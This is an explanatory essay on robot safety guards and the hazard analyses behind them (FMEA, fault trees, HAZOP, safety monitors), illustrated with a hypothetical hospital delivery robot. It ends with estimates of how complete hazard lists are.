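# Safety guards and the hazard lists they are built from: the systems-theoretic critique

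## What a guard layer does and what it takes for granted

A guard layer, or guard for short, is a simple protective function that sits beneath a more complex controller and overrides it when a sensor detects a sign of danger. A familiar example is a mat that cuts the power to a factory robot when somebody steps on it. Engineers decide in advance what a guard watches for and what it does, based on a hazard list, which is a written record of the dangers they have identified in the system and how they could arise. Since the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the systems-theoretic school around her have argued that such lists miss an increasingly common kind of accident, in which every component works as specified.

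### A hospital robot and its guard

A hospital delivery robot, for example, has a wheeled base with an arm on top. It carries medicines, linen and meals between wards and takes spoken requests, so a nurse can ask it to bring a blanket to bed twelve or move a chair that is in the way. A planner, the complex controller, turns each request into a route and a series of arm movements. The guard sits beneath the planner. It has a laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane just above the floor and a bumper that runs around the base. When either detects something close, a circuit cuts the drive power (the current to the wheel and arm motors), the brakes come on, and the planner cannot override the stop.

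The imaginary robot's guard is an ordinary one. Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019) describes a very similar guard on a family of wheeled bases that carry up to 250 kg around factories and other workplaces. If an obstacle enters the zone that the laser scanner covers, the base slows at a constant rate to a standstill, the wheel motors lose power after a short delay, and holding brakes engage.

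Such a guard is appealing largely because it has so little to get right. It needs no model of blankets, beds or speech, and it works even when the planner is wrong. If the planner mishears "bed twelve" and sends the robot towards the nurses' station, the scanner still stops the robot before it reaches the nurse. An engineer can also analyse and test the stop circuit far more thoroughly than anyone could test the planner.

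### Four pieces, four assumptions

A guard of this sort consists of a signal, a trigger, an action and a safe state. The signal is what the sensor measures, and the trigger is the condition on that signal at which the guard acts. The action puts the robot in the safe state, in which it stands still without power. The designers assume this state is harmless. Each of the four parts rests on an assumption that the guard cannot check.

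A guard works only if its signal tracks the danger. Sensors can't measure danger directly, so the designers use the scanner's distance to whatever crosses its plane as a proxy. This often works, but the scanner on the LD bases detects objects 190 mm tall, so it misses a hand resting on the floor. It also has nothing to detect at downward stairs, which is presumably why Omron tells site operators to put a continuous physical barrier in front of them, preferably 250 mm high because floors are never quite flat. When two of the bases meet head-on, each laser shines several inches into the slot that houses the other's laser, and both robots get the distance wrong even though neither is broken. A robot from another manufacturer, MiR, stops for obstacles wider than about 70 mm, according to the manual page *Field switching and Personnel detection*. A walking stick and the pole of a drip stand are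 both thinner than that.

The arm makes this worse because it may reach beyond safety fields that were originally meant for transport and delivery, as a robot manual warns in its chapter on *General Hardware Information*. In the hospital, a scanner near the floor can report clear space while the arm swings at the height of a seated patient's face. If the patient is in bed, only the wheels of the bed cross the scanner's plane.

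The trigger also has to come early enough. A base moving at speed $v$, with a delay $\tau$ between detection and braking and a deceleration $a$, travels

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stands still. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s² (illustrative values, not a manufacturer's), a robot at 2.1 m/s, the forward speed limit of the LD bases, needs about 2.6 metres. At 0.3 m/s it needs about 10 centimetres. This is why the protective fields on MiR's robots, the zones in which an obstacle brings on a stop, grow as the robot speeds up. The sum also takes the other party to be standing still. A visitor who steps out of a doorway one metre ahead of the fast robot is already too close when the scanner first registers her.

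On Omron's LD bases, the laser's protective fields apply only above 300 mm/s, or 225 mm/s on some models. Below that speed, the base still uses the scanner's data to avoid obstacles, and it has a bumper or a rear sensor that works at every speed, but neither of these has a safety rating. The bumper stops the base only once something presses on it with at least 67 newtons, roughly the weight of a 7 kg object, so the person has already been hit. When the base turns on the spot, an obstacle in its path of rotation doesn't trigger an emergency stop, and Omron tells staff to stand clear. The designers seem to have judged that a slow bump is tolerable. That may well be right for trained workers, whom Omron also advises to wear steel-toe shoes, but it is much less obvious for a patient two days out of hip surgery.

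The action then has to work. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) note that a control that must detect and correct a dangerous condition may miss it, detect it without correcting it, or correct it too late. They prefer passive controls, which rely on physics instead. A lorry's air brakes, for example, are held off by air pressure, so a burst line applies them. The wheel brakes of the LD bases are somewhat similar, since releasing them with the button takes battery power. Leveson and Thomas also class a light curtain that cuts a robot's power as passive. That seems too broad, at least for a scanner that has to select its zone according to speed.

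This is the assumption engineers are best at checking, and they can put a number on it. For the object-detection function on its smaller bases, Omron gives a probability of dangerous failure of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 670 years of continuous running. That rate is low, but it covers only failures of the parts that perform the stop function. It doesn't measure whether the scanner's plane is at the right height for the people in the building.

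Finally, the safe state has to be harmless where and when the robot enters it. IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, an entry in the oil-drilling industry's glossary, reproduces a definition from an ISO technical report. The definition's notes allow that some states are safer than others, that some are safe only while something keeps controlling the process, and that a state that is safe for one protective function may increase the danger for another. A robot standing still in a ward corridor is no threat to the person it stopped for, but it is a serious obstacle to a resuscitation team coming the other way. Moving it by hand may not be quick, because the brake-release button does nothing when the battery is flat and some of the LD bases are hard to push even with the brakes off. An arm that loses power while a patient is leaning on it for balance could let the patient fall.

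Standing still is nearly always fine on a factory floor, and Omron intends the bases for indoor industrial or professional environments. It wants only trained people near them and rules out areas open to the general public unless somebody has done a risk analysis. Anyone who modifies a base must reassess the risks of the whole machine. A hospital that bolts an arm to a base and sends it down a corridor full of visitors therefore has to establish all four assumptions again, and Omron's figures will help with only one of them.

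### Hazard, cause, failure and loss

Engineers use "hazard" to mean different things. The everyday definition is a "potential source of harm", as given in the entry for *hazard* (2013) in the International Electrotechnical Commission's official vocabulary. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft for the next edition of the basic international standard on machine safety, uses the same words. By this definition, the robot's moving arm is a hazard for as long as the robot is in use. The definition suits someone who walks around a machine and lists its blades and hot surfaces.

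Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in the worst-case surroundings. For example, "the robot is moving towards a person and can no longer stop in time" is a hazard. A moving arm alone is not, because the robot has to move its arm to do its job; they make the same point about an aircraft in flight. The definition also limits hazards to things the designers can influence, such as how fast the robot passes a doorway, and excludes things they cannot control, such as whether a visitor steps out of it.

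From here on, *hazard* has this second meaning. It fits guards better, since a trigger is an attempt to recognise a state. The gap between the two vocabularies is smaller than it looks, because ISO has a separate term, "hazardous situation", for circumstances that expose a person to a hazard. (The draft also keeps the word "guard" for physical barriers such as fences and covers, and its name for devices like the scanner is "sensitive protective equipment".)

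In the handbook, a loss can involve anything of value that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable to lose, including lives, property, a mission or a reputation. This is broader than ISO's "harm", which means injury or damage to health. If the hospital says that a two-hour delay in an insulin dose is unacceptable, that delay is a loss.

A cause is whatever brings the hazard about, such as worn brakes, a misheard request or a wet floor. Much of a guard's value depends on the distinction between causes and hazards. The scanner stops the robot short of a nurse whatever sent it towards her, even if nobody listed that cause, provided that the cause has not also disabled the guard. Gaps in a list of causes are therefore often survivable, but a hazard missing from the hazard list is more serious, because nobody has built a guard for it.

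A failure is one kind of cause, in which a component stops doing what its specification requires. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, since nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Similarly, a scanner that misses a hand on the floor has not failed if its specification only requires it to detect objects 190 mm tall.

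### Reliability and safety

If failure is only one sort of cause, then making components more reliable will not by itself make a system safe. Leveson regards the belief that it will as one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned events that involve an unacceptable loss. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule for years while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. An old railway semaphore with a weighted arm, which Leveson and Thomas give as an example of fail-safe design, can be unreliable and still safe. When its cable breaks, the arm drops to "stop". Frequent breaks would delay trains, but they would not send a train past a signal that should have held it.

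The two properties can also conflict, as they do in a guard. Every stop interrupts a delivery, so making the scanner more sensitive makes the robot a worse courier, though it usually bumps into fewer people. That gain in safety depends on standing still being harmless. Where the safe state brings a danger of its own, as in the corridor with the resuscitation team, needless stops reduce safety as well as punctuality. According to the technical report behind IADC Lexicon's definition, the permitted rate of false alarms should therefore take that added danger into account.

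### What the protection depends on

Somebody has to think of a danger before anybody can build a guard against it. ISO states that designers can eliminate a hazard or reduce its risk only once they have identified it. The hospital robot has a scanner because an engineer wrote down that the base might run into a person. Engineers draw up such lists using systematic methods, including failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees. A list can still omit a danger for two reasons. The analysts may have overlooked something their method could have caught, or the danger may not be of the kind that such lists record. Leveson and Thomas argue that methods which look for failing components cannot identify accidents that arise from interactions between components in good working order. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, is meant to account for those accidents too.

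The answer matters most when the controller above the guard is open-ended, meaning that its designers have not fully specified its tasks, actions and surroundings in advance. The robot's planner is open-ended because nobody can list beforehand everything that staff, patients and visitors will ask it to fetch, hold or move. When the robot was only a cart, its designers could reasonably suppose that the worst thing it could do was drive into somebody, and that stopping would prevent this. Now a patient can ask it for a steadying arm while getting out of a chair, and the scanner may detect his feet and cut the power when he is halfway up, which could make him fall.

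## How a hazard list becomes a guard

Engineers can build a hazard list in several ways. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the machine's parts, fault tree analysis with an accident already named, and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) with a description of what the machine is supposed to do. The starting point largely determines which hazards an analyst can list. When she applies the three methods to the hospital robot, she finds different hazards with each, and one serious hazard has no natural place in an FMEA.

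### FMEA works part by part

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system. They split the system into components, assigned each one a function, and asked how it might fail to perform that function, what could cause the failure and what would follow. The effect of a failure at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. They then scored each failure. Choosing countermeasures is normally the last step, but their study did not include it.

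The score is the risk priority number, the product of severity, occurrence and detection:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

With each factor on a scale from 1 to 5, the number runs from 1 to 125. One row for the hospital robot's scanner might look like this, with invented scores:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Laser scanner |
| Function | Report anything that crosses its plane |
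| Failure mode | Reports clear space when somebody is there |
| Cause | Film of dried disinfectant on the window |
| Effect | Base drives on until the bumper touches the person |
| Severity | 4 |
| Occurrence | 2 |
| Detection | 3 |
| RPN | 24 |

The detection score follows the usual convention, in which 5 means nobody is likely to notice the problem in time. Sulaman and colleagues reverse the scale, giving a fault that existing checks will probably catch a higher number than a hidden one. That seems hard to defend if the number is meant to show where effort should go. On the usual scale, a daily test with a dummy leg might lower the detection score to 1 and the RPN to 8.

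The risk priority number (RPN) ranks hazards only roughly. Suppose the analyst gives a fatal fall a severity of 5, an occurrence of 1 and a detection score of 2. Its RPN is the product of these scores, 10. Scuffed skirting boards with scores of 2, 3 and 2 have an RPN of 12, so a hospital that worked down the list by RPN would repaint them before it acted to prevent the fall.

Listing failure modes separately is still useful. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. If any failure of either amplifier brought the system down, the probability of losing the system would be about 2 × 10⁻³. But 90% of the failures leave an amplifier "open", which is harmless while the other one works. Another 5% are short circuits, which always bring the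 system down. The remaining 5% are spread across 28 other modes, all of which the handbook conservatively counts as critical. The probability of losing the system to a single failure is then 2 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the cruder estimate.

In FMEA, an analyst can use a catch-all row to make pessimistic assumptions about failure modes she hasn't studied, as long as they belong to a part on her list. She has no such row for problems that don't belong to any part.

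For example, a patient may be sitting up in bed when the robot brings her blanket. She leans out to take it, and her face is now in the path of the arm. The scanner detects nothing because her legs are on the mattress, and nothing is touching the bumper. Every component is meeting its specification, so the analyst has no failed part to list the event under. The analyst could use the form loosely and write "does not detect a face" as a failure mode of the scanner, but would have to think of the leaning patient first, and the form doesn't help with that.

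FMEA also considers faults one at a time. The scanner row above describes a scanner fault with the bumper working, and the bumper's row would describe the reverse. Stamatelatos and colleagues make this point about the method in general, and warn that filling in the form can take the place of analysis. This is tempting when a robot has several hundred parts.

### Fault trees work backwards from an accident

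A fault tree shows how combinations of events can lead to an undesired event, called the top event. The analyst names the top event and asks what could cause it. She asks the same of each answer until she reaches basic events that she sees no need to break down further. Gates connect the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the gate's inputs occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

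The technique came out of American missile and aerospace programmes and was popular by the mid-1960s, but NASA was slow to adopt it. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was so low that it put the agency off numerical risk analysis. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

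For the hospital robot, the top event could be "the robot runs into somebody and keeps pushing". The tree counts encounters, meaning occasions on which the planner steers the robot into somebody's way. With illustrative numbers, the scanner is blind in one encounter in 1,000 (event A) and the bumper is stuck in one in 10,000 (event B). Both have to happen, so an AND gate joins them:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = 10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$$

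A and B form the tree's only minimal cut set, a combination of basic events just enough to cause the top event. At 100 encounters a day, the tree's predicted rate is one such accident about every 270 years.

The multiplication is valid only if A and B are independent. If both sensors run through the same connector, a loose plug could disable both. If, for this reason, the bumper is also stuck in one of every hundred cases where the scanner is blind, the probability rises to 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the first figure. Experienced analysts look for such common causes, and the NASA handbook tells them to be suspicious of cut sets of similar parts, such as identical valves that might share a manufacturing defect.

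A branch that nobody drew can do more damage to the estimate. Let C be the event that the arm strikes somebody who is leaning in above both sensors, with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per encounter. C is enough by itself, so it forms a second minimal cut set. The usual approximation for small probabilities is to add up the cut sets:

$$P(\text{top}) \approx 10^{-7} + 10^{-4} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-4}$$

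The true probability is about 1,000 times the one in the analyst's tree, so the hospital can expect an accident about every hundred days instead of every 270 years. A better scanner would hardly help. One that was blind only a tenth as often would reduce the true probability by less than 0.1%, even though the probability in the tree would fall from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸.

Fault tree notation can represent C. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human errors, software errors and "any other pertinent events" as entries, so an event can appear in a tree even if nothing breaks. But they also state that a tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic and does not model every possible cause. The branch for C is missing because the analyst didn't think of it. Repeatedly prompting analysts to look for faults may make such omissions more likely, as Leveson's school maintains, but the arithmetic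 above doesn't show that it does.

A fault tree also covers only the causes of its top event. If nobody names "a patient falls while holding the arm" as an event to analyse, the collision tree will not reveal it, however carefully it is built.

### HAZOP works from what the robot is meant to do

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early to mid-1960s. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers write that a HAZOP team examines how a process runs and how it might depart from its design, whereas FMEA deals with equipment reliability. In a chemical plant, the team goes through the pipes and vessels one by one. It states what each is supposed to do (the design intent) and combines a set of guide words with the quantities that matter there, such as "no" with "flow" to give "no flow". The team then works out the causes and consequences of each deviation and whether existing safeguards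 are enough.

Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, lists seven standard guide words and notes that a team can also apply them to the steps of a procedure. For the step "hand the blanket to the patient in bed twelve", they might produce the following:

| Guide word | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The robot keeps hold of the blanket | The patient tugs at it |
| More | The arm reaches too far | It presses on her chest |
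| Less | The arm stops short | She leans out of bed towards it |
| As well as | The gripper also catches a drip line | The line comes out |
| Part of | The gripper releases only one corner | The blanket trails under the wheels |
| Reverse | The robot pulls the blanket away from her | It pulls her along too |
| Other than | The robot hands her something else | She takes another patient's tablets |

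The leaning patient appears in the third row. The team can identify this case just by asking what happens if the arm does less than it should, without imagining a broken part. Critics can easily overlook this strength of the older methods.

Robot engineers have found dangers of this kind in practice. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, analysed a wheeled base with an arm that worked alongside people. In one row of their analysis, rated "serious", the robot presents its gripper late, when the user is no longer paying attention, and the gripper may hit him. In another, rated "moderate", the arm's path is calculated without the requirement to keep a box level, and the parts inside fall on somebody.

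They used HAZOP-UML, a version of HAZOP for robots that applies the guide words to diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software. The diagrams show what people use the robot for, what messages they exchange with it, and what states it can be in. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) reports that the method is simple to learn and apply, but that its main limit is how much expertise an analyst needs to turn the finished tables into a set of hazards.

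A HAZOP depends on the design intent. Primatech argues that guide words can generate any conceivable deviation, but warns that a team will miss scenarios if it hasn't fully defined what the process is meant to do. In its experience, teams often just pick quantities from a checklist. The hospital's team could anticipate a patient grabbing the robot's arm during the blanket delivery by asking what might happen "as well as" the handover. But if a patient asks the robot for help getting out of a chair and no document mentions that task, the team has no statement to apply the guide words to. A plant engineer can at least follow every pipe, but nobody can go through every request that patients haven't made yet.

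Even with a complete design intent, a HAZOP relies on people who get tired. Pasman and Rogers recommend half-day sessions because teams get much less done in the afternoon. They add that HAZOP has long been weak on human error and organisational failure, and that no team can guarantee it has reviewed every possibility.

### From a row in a table to a stop

An entry in these tables can stop a robot only after somebody turns it into a condition that a sensor can detect and an action that the robot can carry out.

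Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, carries out that work on a robot from the French company Sterela. The robot drives along airport runways at night and measures the brightness of the lights with a sensor on a side arm, which passes 15 to 20 cm above each lamp. HAZOP-UML produced 1,623 deviations. The analysts interpreted 226 of them and gave 97 a severity above zero, and those 97 were reduced to ten hazards. Operating rules covered five, such as the danger of working on a runway that is open to planes. The mechanical design covered another, debris on the runway. The guard, which Masson calls a safety monitor, was assigned the remaining four: excessive speed, being unable to clear the runway, entering a forbidden zone and hitting an obstacle.

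The forbidden zone shows the steps most clearly. One HAZOP row combines the operator's message "load map" with the guide word "other than". The operator loads the wrong map, and the robot may drive through an area that is closed to it. The analysts rated this as highly severe. The hazard is movement in an unauthorised zone, and the corresponding safety constraint (Masson's term is "invariant") is that the robot must not enter one. To make the constraint checkable, Masson expresses it as a limit on the distance $d$ to the zone and divides the possible states into bands:

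$$
\begin{aligned}
d \ge d_w &: \text{safe} \\
d_c \le d < d_w &: \text{warning} \\
d < d_c &: \text{catastrophic}
\end{aligned}
$$

The robot can't get from the safe band to the catastrophic one without passing through the warning band, so the guard acts there. The trigger is $d$ falling below $d_w$, the action is a full stop, and the safe state is standing still. The warning band has to be at least as wide as the worst-case stopping distance, including the guard's reaction time. That distance is about 1.3 metres at 1.4 m/s, the speed limit for the light measurements, using the illustrative 0.2-second delay and 1 m/s² deceleration given earlier for the hospital robot. The guard has to act as soon as the robot enters the warning band, because if it waits, the robot may be too close to the zone to stop in time.

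The wrong map could defeat this guard too. The distance depends on the positions of the robot and the zone. If the guard took the zone's position from the same faulty map, it would keep the robot away from the wrong place. The analysts therefore recommended physical markings around the zones, so that the robot could detect the zones even with a bad map.

Turning the list into guards also exposed shortcomings in the robot's design. Its two laser scanners sat low on the base and could not tell a lamp from a person. A collision guard that relied on them would have kept the robot away from the lamps it was there to measure. Masson's solution needed a third scanner, on the side arm, to distinguish low obstacles from tall ones. It also needed a second action, because the robot could not do its work if it came to a full stop near every lamp. When a low obstacle is under the side arm, the guard prevents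 the robot from turning towards it but lets it drive on.

Masson checks such combinations with a software tool that searches for rules under which the robot can never reach a catastrophic state but can still do its job. By default, doing its job means being able to get from any non-catastrophic state to any other. The forbidden-zone guard fails this test because a robot that has stopped at the edge of a zone can't leave by itself. Masson had to relax the requirement, so the safe state depends on someone being available to walk out, move the robot and restart it after a stop.

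Masson and colleagues worked on a machine that was closer to the hospital robot. Their 100 rows with a severity above zero led to 13 constraints. One rule requires the arm to be folded whenever the base is faster than some speed $V_0$:

$$(\text{arm folded}) \;\text{ or }\; (v < V_0)$$

A guard that enforces this rule needs two signals, the arm's position and the base's speed, and works best with two actions, braking the base and locking the arm. It has to brake before the base reaches $V_0$ if the arm is out, and lock the arm in place if the arm is folded and the base is already moving fast. Masson also tried the brake alone and found that the resulting rules were safe but kept the robot from states it needed to reach.

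In the hospital, this guard would stop the arm from sweeping along the corridor at head height. It would do nothing for the patient leaning out of bed, because the base is standing still and the arm has to be out to hand over the blanket. She needs a different guard. The table below sets it beside guards for two of the dangers found earlier:

| Entry in the list | Trigger | Action | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
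| FMEA: disinfectant film on the scanner | The scanner's self-test reports a dirty window | Cut drive power | Base at a standstill |
| Fault tree: the robot runs into somebody and keeps pushing | Pressure on the bumper | Cut drive power and brake | Base at a standstill, possibly still touching the person |
| HAZOP: the patient leans towards the arm | Force on the arm above a limit | Halt the arm | Arm still, possibly with the patient's weight on it |

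The work in the second and third columns is less systematic than it looks in the tables. Masson reports that no method existed for turning a hazard into a checkable constraint when the right signals or actions were missing, so the result depended on the analyst's expertise. *SMOF*, the journal paper on the same approach, likewise describes specifying such safety rules as hardly explored.

### A guard that ignores causes

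Unlike the other two guards in the table, the first reacts to a cause, dirt on the window, so it can't stop the robot from hitting a patient for any other reason. The bumper reacts to a dangerous state and works whatever caused it.

The best argument for guards, and a strong one, is that engineers don't have to foresee how a hazard will arise. The scanner stops the robot whether the planner misheard the nurse, crashed while its last speed command was still in force, or learned from bad training to cut corners at doorways. The engineers who built the guard only needed to know that a moving base close to a person is dangerous.

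Leveson herself has made essentially this argument. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anybody having predicted every way it might sink. They rank protection systems in general among the least effective and most costly ways of making something safe, and would rather remove the hazard, for instance by giving the robot an arm too weak to hurt anyone. That preference concerns what engineers should try first and doesn't contradict the lifeboat argument.

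A little algebra shows how much the argument achieves. Let cause $i$ bring about the dangerous state $\lambda_i$ times a year, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the guard then fails to stop the robot. The expected number of unstopped events per year is

$$N = \sum_i \lambda_i q_i$$

If the guard works equally well whatever the cause, every $q_i$ has the same value $q$, and the sum reduces to $q\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the total number of times a year that the robot gets into the state. The hospital can estimate $\Lambda$ from the guard's log, after removing false alarms. If the scanner stops the robot 20 times a week because the planner is steering it at somebody, $\Lambda$ is about 1,000. With $q = 10^{-3}$, the hospital should expect the scanner to miss about one person a year. It can work this out, and conclude that it needs a good bumper, without learning why the planner steers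 the robot at people.

The simplification fails for causes that also disable the guard. Suppose a wheel sensor reads too low, so the base drives faster than the reading indicates. If the guard uses the same sensor to choose its protective field, the field will be too short. For this cause $q_i$ may be close to 1, and a single such event can matter as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. The wrong map at the airport was a similar problem. Engineers therefore still have to look for shared causes, but that search is much shorter than looking for everything that could go wrong with a planner.

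The list now has to cover every dangerous state, and there are usually far fewer dangerous states than causes. The airport robot's 97 harmful deviations came down to ten hazards, and the 100 rows for the base with an arm came down to 13 constraints. For the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, analysts drew only three fault trees, with top events such as accidental ignition of the motor. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider those three enough for a complete overview of the system.

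A missile in its silo, though, has one job and sits idle for nearly all of its life, while the hospital robot gets a new job every few minutes. The robot's dangerous states are probably still much easier to list than its planner's mistakes, but the list will be longer than three sheets of paper.

### What still has to go on the list

The hazard list has to include the dangerous states. The hospital robot's arm adds some that a cart never had, such as hot tea held over a patient's lap or a drip line pulled tight. Some of the new states don't depend on the robot moving. If the robot lays a blanket over the face of a patient who can't lift his hands, the patient is in danger even while the robot stands still, yet every guard described so far would classify the robot as safe.

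The signal a guard receives can also differ from the actual state. Masson recalls a July 2016 accident at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley, where a Knightscope security robot drove into a toddler and slightly injured him. The child had fallen over, and the robot could not detect him on the ground. Listing the obvious hazard, "robot about to run into a child", would not have been enough, because somebody also had to write down that children fall over.

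The airport's collision guard depends on a similar assumption. Its stopping distance allows for pedestrians moving at about 5 km/h, because an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot is working. If a van driver ignored the rule, the van could approach much faster, and the guard would signal correctly but too late.

Finally, the list has to cover situations in which the guard's action does harm. Masson cites Malm and colleagues (2010), who found that most accidents between people and robots involve crushing a person against an object. If a guard cuts the power at that moment, the person stays trapped and the injury may get worse. Two sensible guards can also conflict. Masson's example is a self-driving car in dense traffic, with one rule that makes it brake when the car in front is too close and another that makes it speed up when the car behind is too close.

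At the airport, a robot that has stopped on the runway is harmless until a plane has to make an emergency landing. The analysts rejected the first idea, which was for the robot to drive itself away, because they would have had to certify the navigation, the battery, the motors and everything else the escape relied on. Instead, the operator fetches the robot, so he has to know where it is. The guard stops the robot as soon as communication fails, so that the last position the operator received is still about right. This will sometimes leave a robot on a runway, which the emergency plan is meant to prevent. The designers accepted this because they had planned for the emergency and had somebody on hand to deal with it.

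No such plan helps a patient who is using the hospital robot's arm to get out of a chair. The scanner can't distinguish him walking past from him leaning on the robot, so the guard stops the robot in both cases. If he is leaning on it, the stop makes him fall. In STPA, the hazard analysis method Leveson's school developed, that stop is an unsafe control action.

### Adding up the harm that is left

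A guard can leave harm behind in several ways, and an improvement in one respect can make another worse. A home-made piece of bookkeeping, which is not an established formula from the safety literature, helps to keep them apart:

$$R = L + U + G$$

$R$ is the remaining harm. $L$ is the harm from listed hazards that the guard fails to stop, $U$ is the harm from unlisted hazards that it doesn't happen to stop, and $G$ is the harm the guard itself causes.

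Because of the words "happen to" in the definition of $U$, the guard gets credit for accidents it prevents by luck. A scanner installed to protect nurses' legs will also stop the robot before it hits an oxygen cylinder left on the floor, even if nobody listed oxygen cylinders as a hazard. State-triggered guards prevent many accidents this way, which is the argument in their favour.

$G$ covers needless stops that hurt somebody and damage from the protective equipment itself. Dulac and colleagues mention the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

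If every accident counts as equally bad, the earlier figures for the hospital robot show the rough proportions. $L$ is the 10⁻⁷ per encounter from the original fault tree, and $U$ is the 10⁻⁴ from the person who leans in above both sensors. For $G$, suppose that the guard stops the robot needlessly in one encounter in 100 and that one needless stop in 10,000 injures somebody. Then $G$ is 10⁻⁶ and $R$ is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. $L$, the part that the engineers calculated from their list, is roughly a thousandth of the total.

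A factory robot that does the same job behind a fence for years might have a $U$ close to zero. A more sensitive scanner would tend to reduce $L$ and perhaps $U$ but raise $G$, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is leaning on the robot when it stops. Engineers can estimate $L$ from the list and the reliability of the parts, and they can learn something about $G$ by watching the guard at work. They can't calculate $U$ from the list, because $U$ consists of what the list leaves out. To get any idea of its size, they have to compare the list with something else, such as another team's list for the same machine or a record of past accidents.

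## How complete hazard lists are, as far as this can be measured

A list of forty hazards may cover every danger in a simple machine but only a small part of the dangers in a complicated one. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know. He writes that common methods such as HAZOP and FMEA cannot answer these questions. Engineers have still tried to estimate completeness. Most of their estimates lie between 55% and 95%, and the lower ones came from comparisons with real accidents.

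### What "complete" could mean

*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) defines completeness both as the share of potential risk sources that an analysis finds and as the share of the actual risk that it finds, measured as expected loss. The two measures can differ widely. The hospital robot's collision tree contained one of two minimal cut sets, so it was half complete by count, but it covered only about 0.1% of the expected loss if every accident is equally bad. Patients have reason to care about the expected loss, but researchers mostly count hazards because weighting a missed hazard requires knowing how often it does harm.

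Either definition requires a total that the analyst doesn't have. One way round this is to aim for completeness within a model. Taylor and colleagues point out that an operator can get a step wrong in only a limited number of ways, such as too early, too late, for too long or on the wrong object, so an analyst can work through them all. Similarly, a HAZOP can in principle cover every disturbance in a plant as its mass and energy equations describe it. In a mailing-list post, *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) argues that any decent method comes with an informal test of completeness relative to a model, and he finds it odd that people call completeness impossible. Drew Rae, whom Ladkin quotes in a follow-up, adds that the question of completeness has a definite answer only if somebody can build a complete causal model of the system and keep it accurate.

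Listing every hazard is hard even for a modest piece of equipment. Taylor and colleagues worked on a new unit at the Danish company Grindsted Products that separated methanol from another chemical. Their analysis forms had no place for a component's height, so the team overlooked the energy of liquid standing in a raised pipe, which could push methanol backwards through a pump. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) asks that an analyst at least know which types of hazard she has found and which she hasn't investigated.

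### Estimating a total from two lists

If two teams analyse the same system separately, the completeness of their hazard lists can in principle be estimated by capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to estimate animal populations. To estimate how many deer live in a forest, they catch and tag some, release them and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

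Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, another lists 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, the total is 40. The two lists together contain 35 different hazards, so about five are on neither. In general,

$$N = \frac{N_1 \times N_2}{N_{12}}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $N_{12}$ is the number of hazards they share. The first team's estimated share of the total, which safety engineers call its efficiency, is $N_1/N$, or simply $N_{12}/N_2$.

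*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) sets out the formula's assumptions when it is applied to inspectors looking for defects in software documents. The inspectors must work independently and search for the same set of defects, which must not change between inspections. The formula allows inspectors to differ in ability but assumes that every defect is equally easy to find.

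### Two contractors and one requirement

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome had an unusually good opportunity to try this on hazards, because the UK Ministry of Defence was paying two companies to compete for a contract to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Both companies worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They also put in similar effort, with one spending 344 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification and the other spending 350.

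An independent safety auditor compared their hazard logs midway through this phase of the project, and a different auditor compared them at the end without seeing the first one's results. The customer had proposed some optional enhancements to the equipment but later dropped them, so Caseley and colleagues give the midway figures both with and without the hazards of those enhancements.

| | Midway, with enhancements | Midway, without them | End |
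|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| In common | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Contractor 1's efficiency | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| Contractor 2's efficiency | 48% | 49% | 88% |

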